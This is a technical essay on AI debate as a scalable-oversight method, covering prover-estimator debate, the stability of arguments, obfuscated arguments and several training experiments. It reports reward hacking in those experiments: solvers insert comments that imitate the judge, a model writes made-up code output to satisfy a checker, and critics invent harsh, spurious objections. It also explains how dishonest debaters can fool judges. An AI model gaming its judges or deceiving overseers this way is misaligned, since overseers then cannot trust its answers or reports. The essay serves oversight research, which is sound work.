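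In theory, the later protocol by Li and colleagues improves on prover-estimator debate. Its worst-case guarantee would also cover the questions about data leaks, and its second debater doesn't need to know how likely the subclaims are. But prover-estimator debate is still the clearest demonstration that a debater can answer an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw.

### The prover's payoff as a warning

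Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that developers can tell whether training has succeeded from the prover's average payoff, without knowing the correct answer to any question. If the prover has learned to answer questions correctly with stable arguments, completeness guarantees it a payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on them. If it can't find such arguments, or makes false claims too often, soundness implies that a good estimator will push its payoff below that threshold.

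The soundness bound even converts a payoff into a minimum accuracy. Rearranging it gives:

P(correct) ≥ (average payoff − η) × ρᵈ⁺¹

With the same figures as before, an average payoff of 0.0035 implies that the prover is right on at least 88% of questions. A payoff of 0.002 implies only that it is right on at least 49%, though its real accuracy could be much higher if many of its honest arguments are fragile.

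This works only if the estimator is close to the best reply that the theorem assumes. Suppose a trained estimator is consistently 2 points too low on the leaves that a dishonest prover selects. The prover then earns 0.02 per debate, about five times the honest payoff, without having to answer any question correctly. A payoff well above 0.0039 is therefore a warning too, because no prover could average more than about 0.004 against an estimator as good as the theorem requires. But a dishonest prover facing a slightly weak estimator could also get 0.0039 by coincidence, and the payoff wouldn't distinguish it from an honest prover.

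A low payoff is better evidence because the completeness bound holds against every estimator. A prover whose average payoff is clearly below the threshold can't be giving honest, stable and answerable arguments on nearly all questions, though we can't tell from the payoff which of these conditions has failed.

Measuring such a small average also takes many debates. If payoffs typically vary by about 0.1 from one debate to the next, developers need around 10,000 debates to estimate the average to within about 0.001. Each debate ends with a judgement of a leaf, so one estimate requires around 10,000 judgements.

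The one published attempt to train models this way produced low payoffs for the provers. Guan and Hou had small Llama models debate questions about long passages, with stronger AI models judging the leaves. In line with the theory, they updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth. Average payoffs stayed mostly negative for the prover with one billion parameters and near zero for those with three and eight billion. The estimators' calibration fluctuated without clearly improving. In a sample debate, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although it had access to the passage.

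The low payoffs correctly indicated that training had not worked, though the theorem's exact threshold doesn't apply because Guan and Hou changed the reward scheme. They trained the estimator directly on the judges' answers to the subclaims, which is possible only when the judges can answer them. This direct training should have made calibration easier to learn than in the debates the protocol is meant for.

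Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and say that scale alone does not explain the failure. Their evidence is weak. The provers often wrote subclaims that were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support, and such debates don't satisfy the theorem's conditions under any training method. Training the largest model for 120 iterations took four days, so they could not test whether more capable debaters would do better. They do not think their results refute the protocol, and they recommend training an estimator on clean subclaims until its calibration improves before letting a prover compete against it.

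## Which true arguments the stability condition excludes

Prover-estimator debate guarantees an honest prover a reward only for stable arguments, so its usefulness depends on how many true claims have a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that their work does not settle this, but the definition of stability shows which kinds of argument qualify and how quickly the reward shrinks for the others.

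### Majorities

Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers support it, and a share *f* of them do. To reverse the conclusion, the estimator has to treat a share *f* − ½ of all the papers as wrong. If it divides that share evenly among the supporting papers, it gives each one a probability of (*f* − ½)/*f* of being wrong. The stability parameter ρ is the reciprocal of this probability, *f*/(*f* − ½).

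| Share of papers in favour | ρ | Honest reward if all three rounds are like this |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 1/16 |
| 75% | 3 | 1/81 |
| Two thirds | 4 | 1/256 |
| 60% | 6 | 1/1,296 |
| 55% | 11 | 1/14,641 |
| 51% | 51 | about 1 in 6.8 million |

The guaranteed reward depends heavily on the margin by which papers support the claim, and hardly at all on the number of papers. If 55% of the papers support a true claim, the guaranteed reward is almost 60 times smaller than if two-thirds do. In practice, the condition therefore excludes many true claims on which the evidence is closely divided, and these may well be the claims people want a debate about.

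Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the condition by comparing it to meta-analysis, in which researchers often drop each study in turn to see whether the conclusion still holds. Li and colleagues likewise think we should be very suspicious of an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgements and would fail if one of them were wrong. The condition is reasonable for a literature review but fits a mathematical proof less well, because each step of a proof can be close to certain even though the proof would fail if one step were wrong.

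### Conjunctions

A conjunction is a claim that holds only if all of its subclaims do. For a true conjunction of *q* subclaims, ρ equals *q*. An estimator whose error is spread evenly over the subclaims, as in the earlier example with ten, is off by only 1/*q* on each but completely wrong about the conclusion, so ρ is at least *q*. It can't be higher, because a conjunction fails only if some subclaim fails, which has probability at most the sum of the *q* errors. The equivalence with fractional block sensitivity gives the same value.

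With ten subclaims per split and three rounds, the honest reward is 1/10⁴, or 1/10,000. A critic who chose branches at random would reach a single false leaf among 1,000 once in 1,000 debates, so the protocol provides no stronger a training signal here than random recursion would.

The later protocol by Li and colleagues doesn't help either. Its guaranteed chance of catching a lie, 1/ρᵈ, is 1/1,000 for this argument, the same as with random recursion. Because ρᵈ is the total number of leaves in a conjunction, their lower bound implies that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can save much work compared with reading the whole argument, unless the claim also has a more stable one.

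The honest prover can improve its reward by splitting the argument into halves, since a conjunction of two has a ρ of only 2:

| Argument | Leaves | ρ | Rounds | Honest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction, ten parts per split | 1,000 | 10 | 3 | 1/10,000 |
| Conjunction, two parts per split | 1,024 | 2 | 10 | 1/2,048 |
| Conjunction, two parts per split | about 1 million | 2 | 20 | about 1 in 2.1 million |
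| Two thirds of 99 papers per split | about 970,000 | 4 | 3 | 1/256 |

For arguments of about a million leaves, the honest reward is about 8,000 times larger if the arguments consist of two-thirds majorities than if they are conjunctions. Conjunctions, in which every part has to be right, cause little trouble when they are short but become a problem when they are long.

Claims that need only one true subclaim have the opposite structure. For these, ρ is 1, because an estimator who wants to deny the claim has to deny every true subclaim outright. For example, a prover who knows where a back door is can easily defend the claim "This program contains a back door". The claim "This program contains no back door" is instead a conjunction over every part of the program. Supervisors who want assurance that something is safe will often be asking for this kind of argument, which the protocol rewards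 least.

When a prover has only a fragile argument for the true answer, it may earn little more reward than a liar, and then it has hardly any incentive to prefer that answer. When Brown-Cohen and Irving say that safety does not require stability, they mean that a prover gains nothing by lying. Its answers may still be false, and developers will avoid relying on them only if they notice that its rewards are too low.

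### Barnes's criticism

In a comment under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive decomposition. She found the paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading. She wrote that perhaps her main point was that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020.

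Those examples were unfavourable. Barnes and Christiano described their obfuscated arguments as "long, complicated, and conjunctive", and the honest arguments for the same physics problems could also be long and fairly conjunctive.

Barnes read the stability condition as excluding any argument in which errors accumulate, including every proof that needs all its steps to be correct. That was a fair reading of the 2025 definition, which required the error on a claim to be smaller than the largest error on its subclaims. Brown-Cohen and Irving gave the example of an estimator that assigns 90% probability to each subclaim and should then assign about 95% to the main claim. But a main claim that needs two independent 90% subclaims to both be true has a probability of only 81%. The 2026 definition lets errors grow and reduces the reward accordingly, so it no longer strictly excludes conjunctions,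 though it still effectively excludes long ones.

Her objection about the physics examples still mostly applies after this change. The honest argument trees had around 30 claims, with less than half expanded, so suppose a complete tree has 64 claims that must all hold. If the prover splits it into halves for six rounds, its guaranteed reward is 1/128, which is higher than its reward for three rounds of two-thirds majorities. But a judge could check all 64 claims without a debate, so this example only shows that the protocol can reward conjunctive arguments that are too small to need it.

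Barnes thought it possible that, for anything the debaters know, there is usually an honest argument compact and stable enough to win. She also thought counterexamples were easy to find and mentioned one of Christiano's, unsupervised translation. A model that has learned a language only from untranslated text may translate a sentence correctly without having any compact argument for its translation. But such cases might be relatively rare, and the honest debaters in 2020 might have used the wrong tactics. They could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

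Her own debate about the two water pipes gives this some support. One short argument for the true answer was that any other answer would allow a perpetual motion machine. An honest prover could have defended that argument without addressing the Bernoulli argument. A dishonest prover relying on the Bernoulli argument would have earned close to nothing on average if neither side could find the error in it.

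### The replies

Irving agreed with Barnes. He said he hoped to see more experiments with human participants and more datasets that probe for obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted such experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply, and to test whether the judges reach the right answer very reliably rather than whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

They also discussed what an honest argument needs besides stability. Barnes pointed out that stability trades off against compactness, and that the key measure is how quickly exploring the tree reveals which debater is dishonest. The quantity ρᵈ captures both, since a less stable argument raises ρ and a deeper one raises *d*. Irving added that the prover must also be able to answer its own subclaims. Otherwise one could satisfy the stability condition with almost no effort by rewriting the problem in an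 algebraic form that supplies plenty of independent evidence, even though the prover might have no idea how to answer the new questions.

Jacob Pfau agreed that finding out how often stable arguments exist was a priority. He already expected language models to keep generalising usefully from subjects with checkable answers to questions whose answers are harder to check. He thought the practical relevance of debate depended on how much work it takes to make that generalisation more reliable for questions such as which experiment a researcher should run next.

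He proposed a test based on what he called "proof advice". The debaters see a textbook's proof of theorem X, but the judge does not, and they argue over whether the textbook uses theorem Y to prove it. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so checking the steps doesn't help. The honest debater has to argue from taste, for example about which proof would be more natural or clear. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like here.

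This seems a good test of how often a debater who knows the truth can find a stable argument for it, and the correct answers are easy to look up. But it tests only completeness. Both debaters know the answer from the book, so the test doesn't recreate a dispute in which both know an argument is wrong but neither can find the error.

In mathematics, debaters could send precise subclaims to a proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step of a formal proof. This would remove much of the problem with conjunctions, because a million-step proof becomes a single leaf that is either valid or not. In the factoring example, the honest debater could submit a formal proof that the test for prime numbers works, while the dishonest debater would have no proof that RSA-2048 has no factor in a range that contains one.

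Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement means the same thing as the original claim. In the physics problems, much of the difficulty is in translating the claim into a formal statement. A checker can verify a calculation about an iceberg, but not that the debater has included all the relevant forces.

### Evidence that fails together

The 2025 version of prover-estimator debate offered a way to make fragile arguments stable, adapted from John von Neumann's method for building reliable machines out of unreliable parts. The prover supports each human judgement with several pieces of evidence and takes a majority vote among them. If the pieces err independently, adding more of them quickly makes the vote far more reliable than any single piece. Even an argument that needs many such votes to all be correct can then be trustworthy.

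A forum post from August 2026, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, works out what happens if they don't. Its author is a newcomer to the field who says that no specialist has checked it. The post imagines a blind spot shared by all the pieces, such as a faulty source on which they all rely. Suppose each piece is wrong 10% of the time:

| Pieces of evidence | Majority wrong if errors are independent | Majority wrong if all share one blind spot |
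|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 10% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 10% |
| 21 | about 1 in 740,000 | 10% |

An audit of individual pieces would find the same 10% error rate in both cases. Weaker correlations also limit how much more evidence helps. If the errors of any two pieces have a correlation of 0.01, averaging any number of pieces leaves at least as much variance as averaging 100 independent ones.

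The basic example is correct, but the post is wrong to call the shared blind spot the worst case. If a random 11 of the 21 pieces fail together, the majority is also wrong. Because only 11 pieces fail each time instead of all 21, this can happen about 19% of the time while each piece is wrong only 10% of the time.

The 2026 definition of stability already allows both patterns, because it lets errors coincide in any way. For a unanimous vote of 21 pieces, ρ is 21/11, or about 1.9. Multiplying this by the 10% error gives the same worst case of 19%. The repaired theorem therefore still holds despite the shared blind spot.

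Under the repaired definition, however, adding evidence helps much less. With 21,000 unanimous pieces instead of 21, ρ would still be about 2. Voting also doesn't make long conjunctions stable under this definition. Suppose a claim requires all ten of its subclaims to hold, and the prover supports each with 21 pieces of evidence. If errors were independent, the chance that any of the ten votes goes wrong would be about 1 in 74,000. Without that assumption, ρ is about 19 for the whole argument, compared with 10 for the conjunction alone, so voting makes the argument less stable.

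Under any definition of stability, a debate about whether most of the evidence supports a claim can still reward a correct answer to that question when the claim itself is false. For example, a dishonest prover could present 21 studies that all use the same faulty survey. For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned in 2025 that the voting method makes safety depend on the evidence being independent, which the protocol doesn't check. They left open how a judge could establish that independence.

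If the debaters know about a shared source, such as a survey, the prover can make the source's soundness a separate subclaim. The main claim then holds if the survey is sound and most of the papers based on it are correct. For a two-thirds majority, this raises ρ only from 4 to 5, but the judge has to know that the source is shared.

The forum post suggests estimating the correlation from past debates with the same prover and refusing to trust votes when the correlation is too high. The post acknowledges that a patient dishonest prover could first build up a clean record. The auditors would also need to know which past evidence was wrong, and finding that out may be as hard as answering the original questions.

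### What the training experiment tested

These calculations assume that debaters can construct and assess arguments competently. In Guan and Hou's experiment, the small Llama models fell short of this. The multiple-choice questions came from QuALITY, a dataset about passages that often run to several thousand words. Each debate began with the claim that a particular option was correct. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 judged the final subclaim by majority vote over several checks.

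Guan and Hou trained the estimator to minimise its Brier score. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. In the one-billion-parameter run, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The prover changed little from the original model, and Guan and Hou thought a frozen copy would probably have behaved much the same.

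The prover barely changed, so it can't have learned much about exploiting the estimator's weaknesses. This fits poorly with Guan and Hou's abstract, which describes agents that converge on strategies for doing so. The prover also had little opportunity to learn. It was updated every fifth iteration, and training lasted up to 100 iterations for all but the largest model, which allows at most 20 updates. The largest model trained for 120 iterations and would have received 24 updates on the same schedule.

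The results are training measures and a sample debate. They don't compare the final accuracy of prover-estimator debate with the two planned baselines, which were a single model answering alone and a conventional debate in which a challenger picks the subclaim to attack. The results therefore don't show whether the estimator's probabilities made debate better or worse.

Besides the poor calibration and the badly chosen subclaims, Guan and Hou list two more departures from the theory's assumptions. Neither debater came close to a best response, and the rewards correlated only weakly with correctness. With this many conditions unmet, the theorems can't be used to predict the outcome.

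The failure seems to come mainly from the training and the models, not from a shortage of stable arguments. The correct answer to a reading question often depends on a few passages that a debater can quote, so many of these questions probably had short, fairly stable arguments that the provers didn't learn to write. Guan and Hou suspect that the protocol's incentives can't be learned. To show this, an experiment would have to start with competent debaters and a calibrated estimator and find that training made them worse.

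Their proposed next steps would come closer to this. They would begin with final subclaims that a program can check, such as whether a quotation appears in the passage. Before any reinforcement learning, they would measure how well the prover breaks down claims. They would also limit the prover to a few types of subclaim, such as quotations and contradictions. Researchers could use the same debates to count how many subclaims would have to be wrong to reverse each true conclusion, which would give a first estimate of how common stable arguments are.

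Guan and Hou would test deep arguments with hidden flaws only after training became stable. That order makes sense, because if a prover can't yet defend a simple true claim, we would learn little about obfuscation from its failure on a harder one.

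## Whether training still improves answers when verdicts are unreliable

Training on debate verdicts can make a model's answers more accurate even if many true claims lack a stable argument and judges often decide debates wrongly. A wrong verdict misleads anyone who relies on it, but training can still work as long as correct answers earn more reward than incorrect ones on average.

### The reward gap

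Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 when the judge accepts its answer and 0 when the judge rejects it. The judge accepts correct answers with probability *a* and incorrect ones with probability *b*. A model that answers correctly with probability *p* then earns an average reward of *b* + (*a* − *b*)*p*, which rises with accuracy whenever *a* exceeds *b*. The difference *a* − *b* is the reward gap, which equals Youden's J.

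With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, the judge rejects 70% of correct answers, but a correct answer still earns three times as much as an incorrect one. The judge's accuracy even falls as the model improves, because there are more correct answers to reject:

| Share of answers that are correct | Share of verdicts that are right | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 42% | 0.26 |
| 95% | 33% | 0.29 |

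A judge who accepts every answer is right 95% of the time when 95% of answers are correct, but the reward gap between correct and incorrect answers is zero, so the model learns nothing from the verdicts.

Detecting a small gap takes many debates. In the example above, about 30 debates over correct answers and 30 over incorrect ones are enough to make the gap twice its standard error. With *a* = 0.21 and *b* = 0.19, it takes about 3,200 of each. The number grows roughly as 1/(*a* − *b*)², so detecting a gap one tenth the size takes about 100 times as many debates.

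Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how the gap affects a common training algorithm. The algorithm samples several answers to the same question, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely. On average, correct answers score higher than incorrect ones by the reward gap divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. The share of incorrect answers therefore shrinks if the gap is positive, drifts if it is zero and grows if it is negative. When the researchers trained a small model to write Python with artificial errors in its rewards, accuracy rose or fell as predicted.

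In this idealised account, halving a positive gap roughly doubles the training time but doesn't change the final accuracy. The account assumes that each step uses enough answers to average out the noise, and that a judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct.

The kind of error matters too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, compares two of Rad and colleagues' runs with the same gap of 0.3. The model scored 20.8 when the verdicts had no errors, 16.0 when most errors were false rejections, and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

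### When false answers earn more

The average gap can be well above zero even when *b* exceeds *a* on some class of questions. Suppose that on 900 of 1,000 questions the judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones. On the other 100, debaters can obfuscate, and the judge accepts 30% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones. The average gap is 0.51. If the model starts out right half the time on both kinds of question and fully learns to give the answers the judge accepts more often, its accuracy will rise from 50% to 90%, but it will have learned to answer incorrectly on all 100 questions where obfuscation works.

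This can happen only if the model can tell the two kinds of question apart. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, so that false answers were rewarded more than correct ones. A Qwen model's accuracy on a standard test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Presumably the model couldn't identify the reversed questions, so it could only learn what was rewarded most overall. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed. Questions that allow obfuscation are probably easier to recognise, since a debater has to decide when to obfuscate.

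### Random and systematic errors

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) considers the same distinction for human judges. Asking enough people averages out random errors, but it doesn't help when most people misjudge a certain kind of question. The protocol then has to reach its conclusion through different questions.

Irving suggests assuming that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that we don't know which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice's claim, may then change the human answers to any set of questions up to that fraction. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives that many errors. The rule rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones, so it lowers both *a* and *b*.

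It is hard to decide which questions to count. People might misjudge only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer every debate into that 1%. Irving concludes that a low error rate on ordinary questions does not make debate safe. In the comments on his post, Wei Dai asked how to measure ε without right answers to compare with. Irving replied that people can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more time and expertise. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until debate stops being useful and then lower it slightly, which he admitted "isn't amazing".

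Training makes systematic errors worse because a model can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately added errors to the checker. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers written in a certain format also mostly delayed it, because the models stopped using that format.

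Systematic false acceptances did lasting damage. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with an accurate checker. The model trained with the "python" checker had learned to write Python-like code followed by made-up output instead of doing the sum.

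This was hard to predict from the checker's initial error rate. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 2% of incorrect ones, and the incorrect answers it accepts are exactly those that contain a certain phrase. The reward gap starts at 0.88. But an incorrect answer with the phrase always gets a reward of 1, while a correct answer gets 0.9 on average, so the model can get more reward by learning to use the phrase than by learning to answer correctly. The gap therefore has to be positive for every kind of wrong answer that the model might learn to give, including kinds that are rare when training starts.

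A critic could help by exposing such tricks. Elasky and colleagues found that debate often lowered *b* and hardly changed *a* in their experiments, but they did no training. During training, the critic also learns and may find tricks of its own.

### Spurious critiques in the July run

Some earlier experiments trained debaters to defend assigned answers. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), for example, one debater defended the correct answer to a reading question and the other a wrong one. This design can measure whether judges improve, but not whether debaters learn to propose better answers.

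In July 2026, researchers reported a training run on competition mathematics in which the debaters chose their own answers. A proposer wrote a solution, a critic attacked it, and a judge accepted or rejected it. One model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, learned to be both proposer and critic, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The researchers compared debates of two and four turns with consultancy and with training on the correct answers. Accuracy rose in every case. Proposals were most accurate after training on the correct answers, less accurate after either length of debate, and least accurate after consultancy.

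The judge, however, became much less accurate after about 50 steps of training on the longer debates, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In some debates it first agreed that the solution was correct, then called it incorrect in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The researchers call such objections spurious critiques and mainly blame the rules, which gave the critic the last word and rewarded it only for rejections. When a copy of the debaters' own model acted as judge, the same thing happened more slowly.

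The reward gap could explain this. The critic's attacks lowered *a*, but if they also lowered *b*, correct solutions still had a better chance of being accepted than incorrect ones. Training could then keep improving the proposer, as in the example with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1. The run used 512 debates per step, so a hundred steps would provide about 51,000 debates, enough to detect a much smaller constant gap of about one percentage point.

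Some of the improvement may come simply from debaters learning to finish within the token limit. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* says they could already solve most of these problems before training, and suggests that this was why the researchers limited the debaters' reasoning to 768 tokens. A judge could encourage this by rewarding complete solutions, without checking the mathematics.

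The results also come from a single random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the consultancy prompts. The run is therefore some evidence that answers can improve while verdicts get worse, but only weak evidence that debate caused the improvement.

### Google DeepMind's comparison with direct training

Google DeepMind's experiment, published in August 2026, used harder problems and stronger models. The solver was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

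In the baseline, the judge read only the solution, while in debate it also read a critic's reply before voting. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. The critic was the same model as the solver, and its reward was the remaining share.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who reads only the solution | 72.6% |
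| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers. The two-point improvement is modest, and the reported 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak is overconfident because the analysis treats several answers to the same question as independent.

After accuracy peaked in the baseline, it fell while rewards kept rising. The solver had learned to insert comments imitating the judge or the critic, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With debate, accuracy levelled off, and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth stayed about the same. Developers can't tell when to stop training without an answer key, so avoiding the later decline is more useful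 than a slightly higher peak.

Some of this stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver's answers. This makes it harder to tell how much of the delay in exploiting the judge came from the critic.

Spurious critiques were a problem here too. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. The critic still objected to trivial ambiguities and rarely conceded, although it was usually instructed to confirm correct solutions.

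Answers improved in the July run even with spurious critiques, but such critiques ruined training in these early experiments. The reward gap could explain both outcomes. If the critic persuades the judge to reject nearly everything, *a* and *b* both approach zero, and so does the difference between them.

In their summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers accept that the critic may lie. After training, they keep only the solver's first answer, so a false critique can do harm only by affecting the reward. But they worry that a word limit could stop the critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

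One test supports the idea that answers can improve despite a dishonest critic. The test used a weakened judge, with its reasoning turned off and its responses limited to fewer than 50 words. The solver had instructions to give wrong answers, and the critic had instructions to argue for the wrong verdict. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge often believed it. Yet the solver learned to ignore its instructions, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as in debates without those instructions.

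In another, less encouraging test, the researchers trained only the critic, using the correct answers. It learned to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument would have an even harder job, because it couldn't point to the error.

### Selecting answers instead of training

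In July 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment studied a substitute for training that takes less compute. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker open-weight model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, scored the results. Choosing the highest-scoring of *N* solutions imitates the effect of training, and a larger *N* imitates stronger training.

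The main results cover only 28 questions, from programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs in Lean. Without a critic, selecting solutions by the judge's score raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles but lowered it on programming, where the judge preferred convincing wrong answers. Adding a critic reversed that decline. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming and puzzles but reduced it on Lean proofs. Debate also did better on programming and puzzles than giving the solver an equal amount of extra thinking.

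Selecting the most damaging critiques, in addition to the best solutions, made no measurable difference overall. It did help on some programming questions, where a stronger critique identified an input that made the program fail. One question asked for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point in a network. For a centre joined to two end points, the proposed formula gave 6. A weak critique also gave 6, and the judge put the solution's chance of being right at 59%. A stronger critique gave 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct figure is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first end point and an average of four more to reach the other, so the stronger critique was also wrong, although it led the judge to the right verdict.

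Answers can improve even if the judge doesn't become more accurate, as long as its scores are informative on average. This is the same condition as a positive reward gap.

Google DeepMind's researchers reached a different conclusion about the critic. In their early experiments, debate did no better than the baseline when the critic did not learn alongside the solver, or when draws were allowed. The results probably differ because selecting the best of 10 or 20 answers applies much weaker pressure than training. A solver may need thousands of attempts to learn what gets past a fixed critic, and only then would a critic that also learns have an advantage. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that its questions may have been too easy, and its small sample could have missed a modest benefit.

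### What obfuscation would do to the gap

Most of the errors in the July run were false rejections. These are a fairly mild problem when debate is used for training, because they slow learning but don't reward false answers. They are much less acceptable if people use the verdicts to make decisions, because a judge who rejects most correct proposals is of little help.

Obfuscated arguments could produce a different pattern, but none of the three experiments showed that such arguments occurred. The problems had checkable answers, and a critic who found a mistake could usually state it in a sentence or two.

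In the earlier example of a 1,024-step argument, a judge who checks 20 steps will find the error in a false argument about 2% of the time. If the judge accepts 90% of the arguments in which the checks find nothing wrong, *a* is 0.90 and *b* is about 0.88, so honesty still earns slightly more. Detecting this reward gap would take about 2,500 debates of each kind. If the dishonest debater splits the claim through 20 levels instead of ten, the argument has about a million steps, and detecting the gap would take about 2.4 billion debates of each kind.

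When the gap is this small, other influences on the judge are likely to determine what the model learns. In the 1,024-step case, if the judge is two percentage points more likely to accept arguments written in the dishonest debater's style, false answers receive more reward than true ones. Liu and colleagues found a shift about four times as large when debaters used rhetorical strategies. Obfuscation alone would remove most of the advantage of true answers without reversing it, but small systematic errors by the judge could then make training favor false answers.

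People might also respond to critics differently than these AI judges did. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved people's accuracy. In contrast, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79% when it judged without an assigned belief, although that drop could be due to chance. Human judges might therefore do better than the models in these experiments, but Google DeepMind's researchers expect developers to use existing models to judge the next generation.

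People may also be systematically biased on the questions where developers most need debate. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that AI safety research includes many tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. On such tasks *b* could exceed *a* from the start, and developers would have no answer key to detect it.

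## Estimating how often debate fails when failures are hard to detect

Developers have to count the judge's mistakes to find out whether false answers are earning more reward than true ones, but the mistakes caused by obfuscation are hard to count. When an obfuscated argument succeeds, the transcript looks like a debate over a true claim, so reviewers will probably make the same mistake as the judge. Suppose judges accept 10,000 claims, 300 of them false, and reviewers recognise the error in only 10. The recorded failure rate is 0.1%, but the real one is 3%. If obfuscation then becomes twice as common, the recorded rate may hardly change.

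Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how often obfuscation arises. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in their 2020 arguments. Someone asked about this in the comments under their post, and the reply was that such experiments would be welcome, but that AI models might be able to use the tactic even if people aren't naturally good at it. A low rate among human debaters would therefore be weak evidence about trained models. Guan and Hou wanted to check whether a calibrated estimator stops a prover from obfuscating, but they did not count obfuscated arguments.

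The missing experiment could be fairly small. If fresh experts failed to find the flaw in any of 20 obfuscated arguments, researchers could be 95% confident that experts like them would fail on at least 86% of similar ones. But this would measure how hard the flaws are to find once someone has built the arguments, not how often a debater trained to win would build them. Developers can treat a low payoff for the prover in prover-estimator debate as a sign that something is wrong, but they can't get that rate from it either.

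### Questions with known answers

Researchers can hold debates on questions whose answers they know and count the wrong verdicts. They don't have to find the flaw in an argument if they already know its conclusion is false. They should count false acceptances and false rejections separately, since obfuscation can cause either.

The usual design is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) as practice for supervising systems more capable than people. Researchers choose a task on which an AI model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, and the experts then assess the result. In Cotra's example, people without medical training would try to get good health advice from GPT-3. She agreed with a commenter that the experts should be "completely and totally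 absent from the training process", because nobody could fill their role if the system outperformed everyone.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes this as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep working until they are convinced that the model performs well. In the outer loop, the experts check whether the non-experts were right, and the researchers improve the method and try again. The aim is a method that lets non-experts succeed on the first attempt, without correction from experts.

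Their own experiment used ordinary conversation with an unreliable AI assistant, not debate. Participants answered exam questions and questions about stories they had too little time to read. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. On each task, the researchers left out one participant who had done better unaided than the assistant. They did this because a sandwiching experiment needs people who lack something the model can supply. Barnes and Christiano had screened their judges for a similar reason, accepting only people who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

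*Empirical Progress on Debate* applies the design to the experiments with hidden stories. The non-expert is the judge, who hasn't read the story, and the expert is someone who has. If debate makes the judge as accurate as the expert, that is some evidence that debate could also help experts supervise a system that knows more than they do.

### How many debates a test needs

If debate fails with probability *p* on each question, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent debates is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence. It is roughly 3/*n*:

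| Debates without an error | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A single error in 300 debates raises the bound to about 1.6%. The New York University experiment with human debaters had 154 debates. Even if obfuscation caused none of the wrong verdicts, the experiment would rule out only rates of obfuscation-caused error above about 2%, and only for questions about stories.

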